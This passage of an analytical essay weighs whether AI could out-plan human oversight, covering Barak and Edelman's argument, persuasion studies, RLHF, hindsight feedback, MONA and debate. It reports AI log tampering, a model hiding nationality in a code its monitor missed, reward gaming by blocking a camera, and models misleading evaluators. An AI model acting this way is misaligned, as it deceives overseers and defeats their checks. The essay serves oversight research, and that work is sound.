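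Bostrom measures these abilities against those of other agents nearby, so an AI that is far better than the others at overcoming opposition will, almost by definition, overcome it. It is an open question whether better prediction would make an AI that much better.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues that people can expect to lose to a stronger player without knowing how they will lose. In *Belief in Intelligence* he compares Garry Kasparov with a lesser grandmaster. A weak player guessing either man's next move can only pick the move he himself thinks is best, so he makes the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is stronger affects only who he expects to win. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, makes the same point about the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov. Like Samuel facing his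 checkers program, they could foresee the likely result but not the moves.

The comparison with Kasparov is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the risk because nobody can describe the machine's winning plan. But people expected Kasparov to win because he had a long record in a game with fixed rules and equal pieces. No AI has such a record at taking control of a country. People would also start with an advantage, since they hold the money, the legal authority and the power switch. Even in chess, a small material advantage can make up for weaker play. According to Astral Codex Ten, when computers first overtook the human champion, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put people back in front.

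### Barak and Edelman's reply

Barak and Edelman's 2022 essay replies directly to the idea that AI would win by out-planning people. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, and they assume for the sake of argument that someone builds an AI that can plan over years, but they doubt that such an AI would have a large advantage.

They divide work by how soon anyone can judge it. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal in their sense, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Running a company or a country is a long-term goal, because nobody can be confident in the strategy until people have carried it out. They argue that people would lose control to AI only if two hypotheses were true:

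1. A powerful AI with long-term goals will exist.
2. In several key areas, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

An AI that plotted against people would face opponents with their own AI tools for short-term tasks such as writing software, finding security flaws and designing products. If those tools were nearly as powerful as the plotting AI, it would have no decisive advantage.

Barak and Edelman's main argument against the second hypothesis is that skill helps less as the horizon grows. Forecasting errors increase further into the future, partly because of chaos, until a sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. They cite Tetlock's advice to forecasters to skip questions that are too easy or impossible and work on those in between, where effort makes the most difference. AI's greatest advantage should therefore be in tasks with a moderate horizon.

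Barak and Edelman illustrate this with two firms. In one, a human chief executive uses AI engineers and advisers. If an adviser recommends selling a product at a loss to gain market share, the executive can understand the reason and check whether the share rises. In the other, the chief executive is an AI whose strategy may have no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only to someone who has followed every possible reply. The board would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work in the real world, where too many unexpected things happen.

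They add that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. It took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can learn it. An AI could therefore explain a good plan to people who would never have thought of it.

The claim about horizons is plausible for forecasts but weaker for plans, because a planner who keeps correcting course doesn't need a long forecast. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, made a related objection in the comments on Barak and Edelman's essay. She argued that weather varies around a stable average, but wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries, so an AI can plan to accumulate them without knowing what will happen in a particular year. Barak replied that a simple rule predicts such trends well and the rest is noise. That may be true of forecasting economic growth, but a planner who knows that wealth tends to grow still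 has to work out how to get it, and some planners may do this much better than others.

Another commenter pointed out that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning would use short-term plans, such as breaking into computer networks. Barak and Edelman expect AI to become very good at hacking, so their argument offers little reassurance about an AI that could get what it wanted quickly. The outcome would then depend on whether people's own AI tools could defend the networks.

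### Swedish executives

Barak and Edelman also offer evidence from human careers. Swedish men took cognitive tests when they entered the army, and economists later matched the scores to the men's occupations. The table shows some of the results.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |
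| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Doctors score higher on cognitive tests than the heads of large companies, who earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about 3 standard deviations above the mean.

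But the executives' scores rise with company size, which suggests that intelligence does help. One commenter reported that *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, another paper using the Swedish data, found the same pattern for company size and pay, although the effect was modest.

We would also expect a moderate average if leadership requires many abilities. Suppose companies choose executives on 12 equally important and unrelated traits, one of which is intelligence. Someone whose overall suitability is 3 standard deviations above average will typically be 3/√12, or about 0.87, standard deviations above average in each trait. This is almost exactly the large-company executives' score, so the figures are consistent with intelligence mattering as much as any other trait.

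The same assumptions give Barak and Edelman some support. A candidate 10 standard deviations above average in intelligence, and average in everything else, would have an overall suitability of 10/√12, or about 2.9, which is only about as high as that of the executives companies already choose. However, an AI may be ahead in several traits, and data on Swedish men can't show what happens so far outside the human range.

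### Training since 2022

Barak and Edelman's case depends partly on how developers train AI. They expected powerful systems to learn from short-term objectives, because the learning signal fades over long tasks. They also argued that such training would not reliably produce long-term goals.

Barak and Edelman give the example of an AI programmer that earns a reward whenever its code passes tests. Suppose the AI later gets to write the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test, accepting a low score now to get easy rewards later. They don't expect this, because training rewarded each task separately. Similarly, a language model could make its text very easy to predict by repeating "blah" forever, but it doesn't, because it learned to predict the next word of human writing.

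Their expectation about short-term objectives is now partly out of date. Since 2024, developers have widely used reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and programming, rewarding them for whole solutions. Training still begins with predicting the next word, but much of the models' skill at longer tasks comes from later stages. Another part of their claim still holds, because no developer can wait ten years to reward a ten-year strategy.

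Long-term goals might still arise by accident. A commenter described a company that rewards an AI programmer for how well its code runs in the first hour. The AI learns to hide faults by altering the logs. The company discovers this a month later and trains the AI against it. The AI may learn to stop, or to alter the logs only in ways nobody will ever discover. The second lesson encourages goals that extend far beyond the first hour. The commenter guessed there was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem under the training methods of the time. He also thought an AI with a hidden long-term goal might behave well in training to protect that goal.

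One of the essay's authors replied that hidden goals would have to arise almost every time to support hypothesis 2. That is right, because otherwise people could use systems that lacked such goals, though they would first have to work out which ones those were.

### People with AI assistants

Barak and Edelman's comparison assumes that people can make good use of AI tools. There is plenty of evidence on this, though most of it comes from short experiments without opponents. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments. In Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers on generative AI. Both analyses use a standardised difference:

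g = (average score of person and AI together − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

| Person and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, the person or the AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helps people, but a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two would alone. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of −0.35 puts a typical combination at about the 36th percentile of the better partner's scores.

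In the 2024 analysis, combining people with an AI beat either alone when the people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. In nearly all the experiments in the analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI.

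Barak and Edelman say in a footnote that teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would add nothing.

These results support half of Barak and Edelman's premise, namely that people with AI tools are stronger opponents than people without them. But if an AI becomes better than people at strategy, a human chief executive who decides when to follow its advice may waste some of its ability, and a rival firm run entirely by AI would not have this problem.

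People may be able to reduce the loss. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. An executive who gives whole designs to AI engineers and tests the results is dividing the work this way. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the studies behind the 2024 results and found that combinations tended to beat both partners when people saw the AI's explanations and also learned whether their decisions had been right. Explanations without this feedback were associated with worse results. Both findings are correlations, and the 2026 analysis used AI agents whose work was checked on samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The difficulty remains for long-term strategy, where feedback comes too late to learn from.

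Kosoy raised a different problem, which is that people have to tell their short-term AI exactly what to do. They can ask it to prove that a program is secure, but the proof may assume the hardware works perfectly, and an attacker can exploit the hardware. Barak expected attackers and defenders to keep finding flaws with similar tools, without either side gaining a permanent lead.

### A small advantage, repeated

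Even if AI's advantage in prediction is small, it may grow through repetition. Suppose an AI makes a series of bets at even odds, in which it either doubles its stake or loses it. If its chance of winning each bet is p, its money grows fastest in the long run when it stakes this share of it each time:

f = 2p − 1

Gamblers call this the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. With a 54% chance of winning, the AI stakes 8% of its money. Over 200 bets it typically wins 108 and loses 92, so its money grows by a factor of:

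1.08¹⁰⁸ × 0.92⁹² ≈ 1.9

| Chance of winning each bet | Share staked | Typical growth over 200 bets | Chance of finishing with less money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 8% | 1.9 times | About 30% |
| 62% | 24% | About 340 times | About 5% |
| 64% | 28% | About 2,800 times | About 2% |

Alexander also estimated 54% and 62% for the best possible AI forecaster, but those figures were average probabilities, not rates of winning bets. His 54% came from forecasts of 64% and 36%, which would win 64% of bets like these, so even his lowest estimate could produce enormous growth.

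The calculation holds only under demanding conditions. The bets have to be independent, since 200 bets that all depend on whether a war breaks out amount to one bet. The AI must also know how accurate its predictions are. If it wins 54% of the time but believes that it wins 62%, it will stake 24% of its money each time and typically finish with about 13% of what it started with. KataGo was similarly overconfident when it was 99% sure of winning games it was about to lose.

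Above all, other people have to keep betting against the AI without adapting. An AI that started with $1,000 and won 62% of its bets would typically have about $340,000 after 200 bets, and would stake about $80,000 on the next one. Somebody who had watched it win would have to accept that bet at even odds. If everyone refused to bet after the first 50 bets, the AI's money would typically have grown only about fourfold. In a real market, large bets also move the price towards the AI's forecast, which reduces its profit.

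Small sums can grow quickly before anyone reacts, as one of Preseen's developers reportedly showed on Kalshi. But a government would have more reason than bettors to notice an AI whose resources kept multiplying, and it would have more ways to respond than refusing to bet.

### Opponents who adapt

Games with hidden information test how well machines do against people who change their play. In 2017, Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 two-player hands against four top professionals. The professionals compared notes in the evenings and looked for weaknesses in the program's play. Overnight, the program worked out better responses to the bets they had been making. It won the match by a large margin.

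Libratus did this by aiming for an equilibrium strategy rather than trying to predict each professional's habits. In a two-player game, such a strategy at least breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and a player bets another $100, either with an unbeatable hand or as a bluff. If one-third of these bets are bluffs, an opponent who calls wins $200 one time in three and loses $100 the other two times, so calling averages zero, the same as folding. Even an opponent who knows exactly how often the player bluffs gains nothing from it. Part of the program's strength therefore came from using a strategy that the professionals could not exploit even if they predicted it.

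Machines took longer to master Stratego, in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces. In 2022, DeepMind's program DeepNash won 84% of its ranked games against expert human players on an online platform. In 2025, Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported a program that was far better than the best human players and cost only a few thousand dollars to train.

The equilibrium guarantee doesn't extend to games with more players, because several of them can combine against the leader. A successor to Libratus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, but poker's rules forbid players to team up. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, form alliances and often break them. Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games in 2022, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. It had to learn from records of human games,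 because programs that practise only against copies of themselves can develop habits that human allies don't understand. Researchers led by Wichayaporn Wongkamjan later studied two dozen more games and found that Cicero won mainly through good tactics but was poor at deception and persuasion.

These results strongly support premise 4 in contests with fixed rules. Skilled people had time to adapt to Libratus and still lost. But people learned to beat KataGo with the adversary program's help. Because the adversary had only a short-term goal, KataGo's defeat is the best example so far of what Barak and Edelman expect from people with AI tools. However, the researchers had a fixed copy of KataGo to practise against, and an AI with something to hide might not let people have one.

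### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman were sceptical that AI could gain much power by manipulating people, pointing out that being smarter does little to help a person get a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy. A commenter replied that arguing with a rock doesn't work either. On this view, only something complicated enough to follow an argument can be persuaded by it, so adults may be easier to persuade than dogs.

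Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against skilled persuaders in 18,978 online conversations. In the main experiments, members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, except those chosen at random from the public, who could win £10.

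| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The leads come from slightly different calculations, so small differences between the rows mean little. The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their results improved so little that it could have been chance.

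The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones. These results support premise 4 only weakly, because the AI could have won without being any better than the debaters at predicting how people would react.

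The experiments also excluded the opponents Barak and Edelman had in mind. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could send text written by AI. A debater with an AI assistant might have matched the AI's speed. The people whose opinions were at stake had no particular reason to resist, and no rival argued the other side.

Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, participants had received a £1 bonus, and those persuaded by the AI gave about 15 pence more of it to Save the Children than those persuaded by professional canvassers. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months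 later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but nobody has tested that.

An AI that needed lasting public support would have to keep persuading people while its opponents did the same. Unlike poker players, those opponents could also change the rules or cut off the AI's access to its audience. But some decisions take only a moment and are hard to reverse. If an AI wanted control of a computer network, for example, it would need to keep an official convinced only until the official had granted access.

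## Approving an AI's actions before their consequences are known

An official who grants an AI access to a computer network must decide before seeing what the AI will do there. Premise 5, that oversight depends on people foreseeing what an AI's actions will cause, applies most directly to such approvals. People also approve AI outputs in training, where their judgements affect everything the system does later.

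### What approval rewards

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers from a model and choose the one they prefer. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Evaluators usually choose between a model's answers as soon as they have read them. The value of advice depends on what happens when someone follows it, so evaluators have to guess how good it is. Training therefore rewards advice that they expect to turn out well. Because the answer itself partly shapes their expectations, a model can earn approval by giving better advice or by making them too optimistic about bad advice.

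Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot for the cheapest television with 8K resolution, which gives a very sharp picture. Sets A and C both have 8K, and cost $1,860 and $1,438 respectively. Set B costs $1,010, but its resolution, which is lower than 8K, is missing from the shop's data. The ratings in the table are invented and run from 1 to 5.

| Chatbot's answer | Rating after the conversation | Rating after delivery |
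|---|---|---|
| C is the cheapest set with 8K | 4 | 4 |
| B is the cheapest set with 8K | 5 | 1 |

The customer prefers the false answer at first because she thinks it has saved her $428. Training on her first rating makes that answer more likely, and training on her later rating makes it less likely. The sets come from an example in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), where a chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended B.

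### Evaluators' error rates

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after it was trained with human feedback. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to judge a computer program. They approved more of the model's answers after training, but the training barely changed how often the model was right.

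| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' errors before training | Evaluators' errors after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading questions, general preferences between chatbots | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The reading questions had two possible answers, so an evaluator who guessed at random would have been wrong 50% of the time. In the worst case, the evaluators were wrong more often than that.

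These figures now look less representative of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the study's code and found that the training had cut the reading passages very short. In 86% to 88% of the examples, the model did not receive enough text to work out the answer. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding convincing.

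The critics repeated one of the two reading experiments with full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, the model learned to do little better than guess. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

Chandna and colleagues therefore weaken the claim that ordinary approval training makes models misleading, but their result also shows that this training depends heavily on what the judge can check. Approval was a good training signal when the judge had a passage containing the answer. Someone judging an action by its effects in ten years' time has no comparable source to check.

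### Hindsight feedback

Liang and colleagues' remedy is to show evaluators the consequences before they rate the advice. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a world model simulates them. After the chatbot gives its advice, a simulated customer decides what to buy, the world model produces the outcome, and only then does the evaluator give a rating. The difference from ordinary feedback is in whose prediction the rating depends on:

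Foresight rating = E[U | evaluator's beliefs after the conversation]

Hindsight rating = E[U | world model's prediction, made without the conversation]

U is how well things turn out for the customer, and E is the expected value. The chatbot can raise the foresight rating by making false claims that change the evaluator's beliefs, but these claims don't affect the world model's prediction because the world model doesn't receive them.

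The researchers trained small language models to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger language model played the customer, the evaluator and the world model. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise, it scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. In the television example, set A scores 0.77 (1,438/1,860), set B scores −1 and set C scores 1.

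In simulated shopping, one chatbot trained on immediate ratings earned an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases scored −0.71. With hindsight training, satisfaction was 0.41, but the purchases scored 0.18.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with the finished chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether the product they had bought met their requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product.

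| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, so a shop that collected only those would not have known that one chatbot was giving its customers much worse advice.

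### What the simulation has to get right

With hindsight feedback, a simulation predicts an action's consequences so that the evaluator doesn't have to. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large world model with the small chatbot's own model, the purchase score fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than −0.71. They argue that an inaccurate simulation does less harm than a misled evaluator because the chatbot cannot make the simulation's errors worse.

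That argument holds for errors that vary from case to case, but if a simulation always misses the same kind of harm, training will favour actions that cause it. The consequences were also easy to simulate in the shopping test, because whether a television has 8K is a fact about the product. Simulating Wiener's bottle factory would require forecasting demand for bottles, which is the problem the evaluator needed help with.

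The simulation must also run for long enough. Liang and colleagues give a limit on how much can be missed when it stops after N steps. As a share of the largest possible difference between two plans, the limit is:

Share missed ≤ γ^(N+1)

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a simulation of 10 steps can miss up to 31% of the difference between two plans. If the evaluator cares more about the distant future and γ is 0.99, the same simulation can miss up to 90%. If the factory simulation stopped in March, the owner would see the record output but not the later bankruptcy.

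Even an accurate simulation shows only the consequences of the action taken. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended one at $950 and called it the only suitable model, although another at $770 also had adjustable racks. The customer would have received a suitable dishwasher and had no reason to complain, because nothing in the outcome would have revealed the cheaper one.

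### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) raise a deeper objection to judging actions by their outcomes. They worry that a capable system will find a series of actions that leads to good-looking results in a way its overseers would reject if they understood it.

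Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action a in situation s that maximises:

r(s, a) + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + γ³ × r₃ + …

The reward for the action itself is r(s, a), and r₁, r₂ and so on are the expected rewards at later steps. MONA removes the later rewards and replaces them with the overseer's approval, A:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

An action's approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, made without seeing what it leads to. The optimisation is myopic because each action earns credit only for its own step, but the overseer looks ahead when giving approval. The system can therefore still learn long plans, provided that each step looks useful to the overseer.

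One test takes place on a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The system earns 1 point whenever it pushes a box into the hole and loses 0.01 points for every step it takes. The game ends when the camera sees a box go in. The designers want one box in the hole, but a system that first parks a box in front of the camera can push in both. Suppose the intended solution takes 10 steps and the trick takes 30:

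Intended solution: 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.90

Blocking the camera: 2 − 30 × 0.01 = 1.70

A system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learns to block the camera so that it can push in an extra box. Under MONA, the system loses 0.01 points for pushing a box towards the camera, and that step gets no credit for the extra box it makes possible later. An overseer who is thinking about how to get one box into the hole has no reason to approve the move. The MONA system pushed in one box, as intended, without anyone having to notice that it could block the camera. When the researchers let the system count rewards from more future steps, it began to block the camera.

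The overseer's foresight did not have to be perfect. When the researchers added random errors to the approvals, the system had to count some future rewards to finish the task reliably. Even with large errors, they found a setting where it finished without blocking the camera.

### Why the two methods conflict

In another of their tests, a language model summarised invented loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any summary that referred to nationality.

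Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. One summary described a Welsh teacher's ratio of income to expenses as favourable. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary described the same figures as a worrying lack of spare income. The monitor did not detect this code. The MONA model did not use it, and scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality.

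The hidden code returned when the researchers made approval depend on outcomes, giving each summary to an unchanging copy of the model and approving the summary if the copy reached the "correct" decision. Farquhar and colleagues see this as a warning about hindsight feedback, including Liang and colleagues' method.

Farquhar and colleagues are right that seeing outcomes can reward a hidden strategy, but MONA would not have stopped the television chatbot either, because the chatbot's false answer was a single step that earned immediate approval. They acknowledge that MONA does not address such cases and would leave them to other methods. Hindsight feedback helps when people misjudge one piece of advice, while MONA helps when a system could combine several harmless-looking steps into something people would reject. A developer can't simply combine the two methods to solve both problems, because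 MONA's protection requires that approval not depend on outcomes.

### The price of staying foreseeable

MONA keeps a system close to plans that its overseer can tell in advance are good. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this limitation with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it beforehand, so a MONA system would probably never have learned it.

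The system can still do better than its overseer. Suppose A is the result an expert would expect if they took over after the action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system that perfectly maximises r + A does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it can choose the expert's action or a better one. But the improvement depends on the expert's expectations about what comes next, and people's ability to plan is limited.

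Overseers could see further ahead by asking a research team or a prediction market how useful an action will be. This would let them approve more ambitious plans, but it could bring back the original problem. In the loan test, traders who spotted the code would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer might approve the summary without learning why it would score well.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose failures they thought could be detected and repaired. MONA can't correct an overseer's false forecast. If the owner of the bottle factory expects sales to hold up, he will approve full output in January and MONA will reward it.

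### Checking instead of finding

The case for approval in advance is stronger if Barak and Edelman are right that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is an answer. Farquhar and colleagues assume the same about plans, so they suggest that overseers judge how useful an action is without having to work out the rest of the plan themselves.

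Some plans are too long even to check. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AIs should argue for opposite answers while a person judges the debate. Suppose they debate whether White can force a win from a given chess position within six moves, counting both players' moves. With 30 options per move, there are again 729 million possible lines. The AI that says "yes" chooses White's moves, and the AI that says "no" chooses Black's. The judge follows the one line they play to its end and sees who was right.

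According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), debate lets a judge with modest computing capacity answer any question in PSPACE, but only if both sides play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though solving them may take an enormous amount of time.

Real judges also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) assumes that a person carries out each check, and bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs it wrongly. If those rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim passes one round at most 30% of the time and three independent rounds at most 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But if the person makes the same mistake in every round, repeating the check adds little.

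### The newest debate experiments

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose between the statements before and after the debate. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general subject. In a comparison condition, judges questioned a single AI adviser that defended one of the two statements.

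| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge with a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge with a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups using a weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both improvements after debates were statistically significant (p = 0.028). The percentages for single judges imply that there were only 92, which leaves a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Debate helped these judges, but it may have left them little more accurate than guessing. The researchers also report a benefit on related claims, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that rise could easily be chance.

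The single-adviser result matters more for everyday approval. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that people who use AI are often deciding whether to accept one model's answer, with nobody arguing the other side. It reports that in earlier experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

People can't judge every action of every AI system, so developers would like weaker AI models to do some of the judging. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.068). They also cite a 2026 experiment in which training through debate improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the weaker model that judged them.

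Oversight is harder when the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system is wider. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best at a given gap, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Consequences that nobody can check yet

All of Carro and colleagues' questions had known answers. People can also check the steps of an AI's mathematical proof as soon as the AI produces it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that checking an AI's reasoning step by step works best in mathematics, where each step has an answer to compare it with, and that open-ended work by AI agents often lacks such answers.

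Suppose an AI proposes that the owner of the bottle factory build a second plant, and says it will pay for itself in ten years. Two AI debaters could expose an arithmetic mistake, a false claim about the price of glass or a permit that the plan overlooked. This would help, because people often don't look for consequences outside their immediate interest. But if the debaters disagree about what competitors will do in the tenth year, they can't narrow the dispute to a fact that the owner can look up.

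Suppose the plan depends on ten independent claims, nine about the present and one about competitors in ten years' time. If the owner is 90% sure of each claim about the present and 60% sure of the forecast, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9⁹ × 0.6, or about 23%. If a careful debate makes the owner 99% sure of each claim about the present, the chance rises to 0.99⁹ × 0.6, or about 55%. Further checking of those nine claims cannot raise it above 60%, because the owner is still only 60% sure of the forecast.

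Both debaters may also make the same mistake. Two copies of KataGo would both have rated its ring of stones as safe until just before the adversary captured it. Carro and colleagues also used two copies of one model, although they assigned the copies opposite sides. If both debaters miss the same flaw, neither can point it out, even when its job is to find flaws.

People also cannot easily learn which judges to trust on such questions, because feedback would take ten years and cover only the plans that someone had approved. Premise 5 is therefore too strong for plans whose merits people can check now, but close to right for irreversible plans that depend on distant consequences.

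The owner can approve many ten-year plans in stages. For example, he could approve the purchase of land, then a small production line, and make each further stage depend on sales so far. Farquhar and colleagues likewise advise designers to make a system's steps no larger than people can judge accurately. Smaller stages let the owner rely partly on observed results instead of forecasts, provided that any harm from one stage becomes visible before he has to approve the next.

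## Decisions made faster than people can review them

Approving a plan in stages works only if somebody has time to review each stage. A fast enough AI could finish ten stages while its overseer is still reading about the first. Wiener's warning about machines too fast to interfere with therefore applies even to an AI that predicts consequences no better than its overseer does.

### Speed, copies and foresight

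An AI could get ahead of decision-makers by acting faster, by running as many copies at once, or by foreseeing more. The first two advantages can overwhelm a reviewer without the third. Suppose a reviewer can check 40 actions a day. One fast system that takes 100 actions a day creates the same queue as ten slower copies that take 10 each:

Backlog after t days = (100 − 40) × t

After 10 days, 600 actions are waiting for review. If the reviewer always checks the oldest first, she reaches the last action of day 10 on day 25, when its effects have had 15 days to develop. By day 100, the delay has grown to 150 days.

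This calculation doesn't depend on foresight. A queue can form even if the reviewer judges every action perfectly and the system can't predict what its actions will cause. An AI with excellent foresight that proposes one plan a month creates no queue, but the reviewer may spend the whole month on the plan and still not understand it.

Adding reviewers helps more when many copies of a system are working at once than when a single system is working very fast. Two more reviewers would clear this queue, because they could check different copies' work at the same time. They could do little about a single system that takes a hundred steps in a second, each depending on the one before. To approve each step in advance, they would have to slow the system to human speed.

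### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At one point the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%. Two US regulators published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), almost five months later.

Markets were already nervous about Greece's debt crisis. A fund company then started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index, according to the findings quoted in Mother Jones' *What caused flash crash* (2010). The timeline combines details from WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

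| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts |
| 2:32 to about 2:41 | High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, absorb the early sales |
| About 2:41 to 2:44 | These traders sell heavily, and the program speeds up |
| About 2:44 to 2:45 | The traders pass contracts back and forth among themselves |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers pause E-Mini trading for five seconds |
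| After the pause | Prices stabilise and begin to recover |
| 2:51 | The selling program stops |

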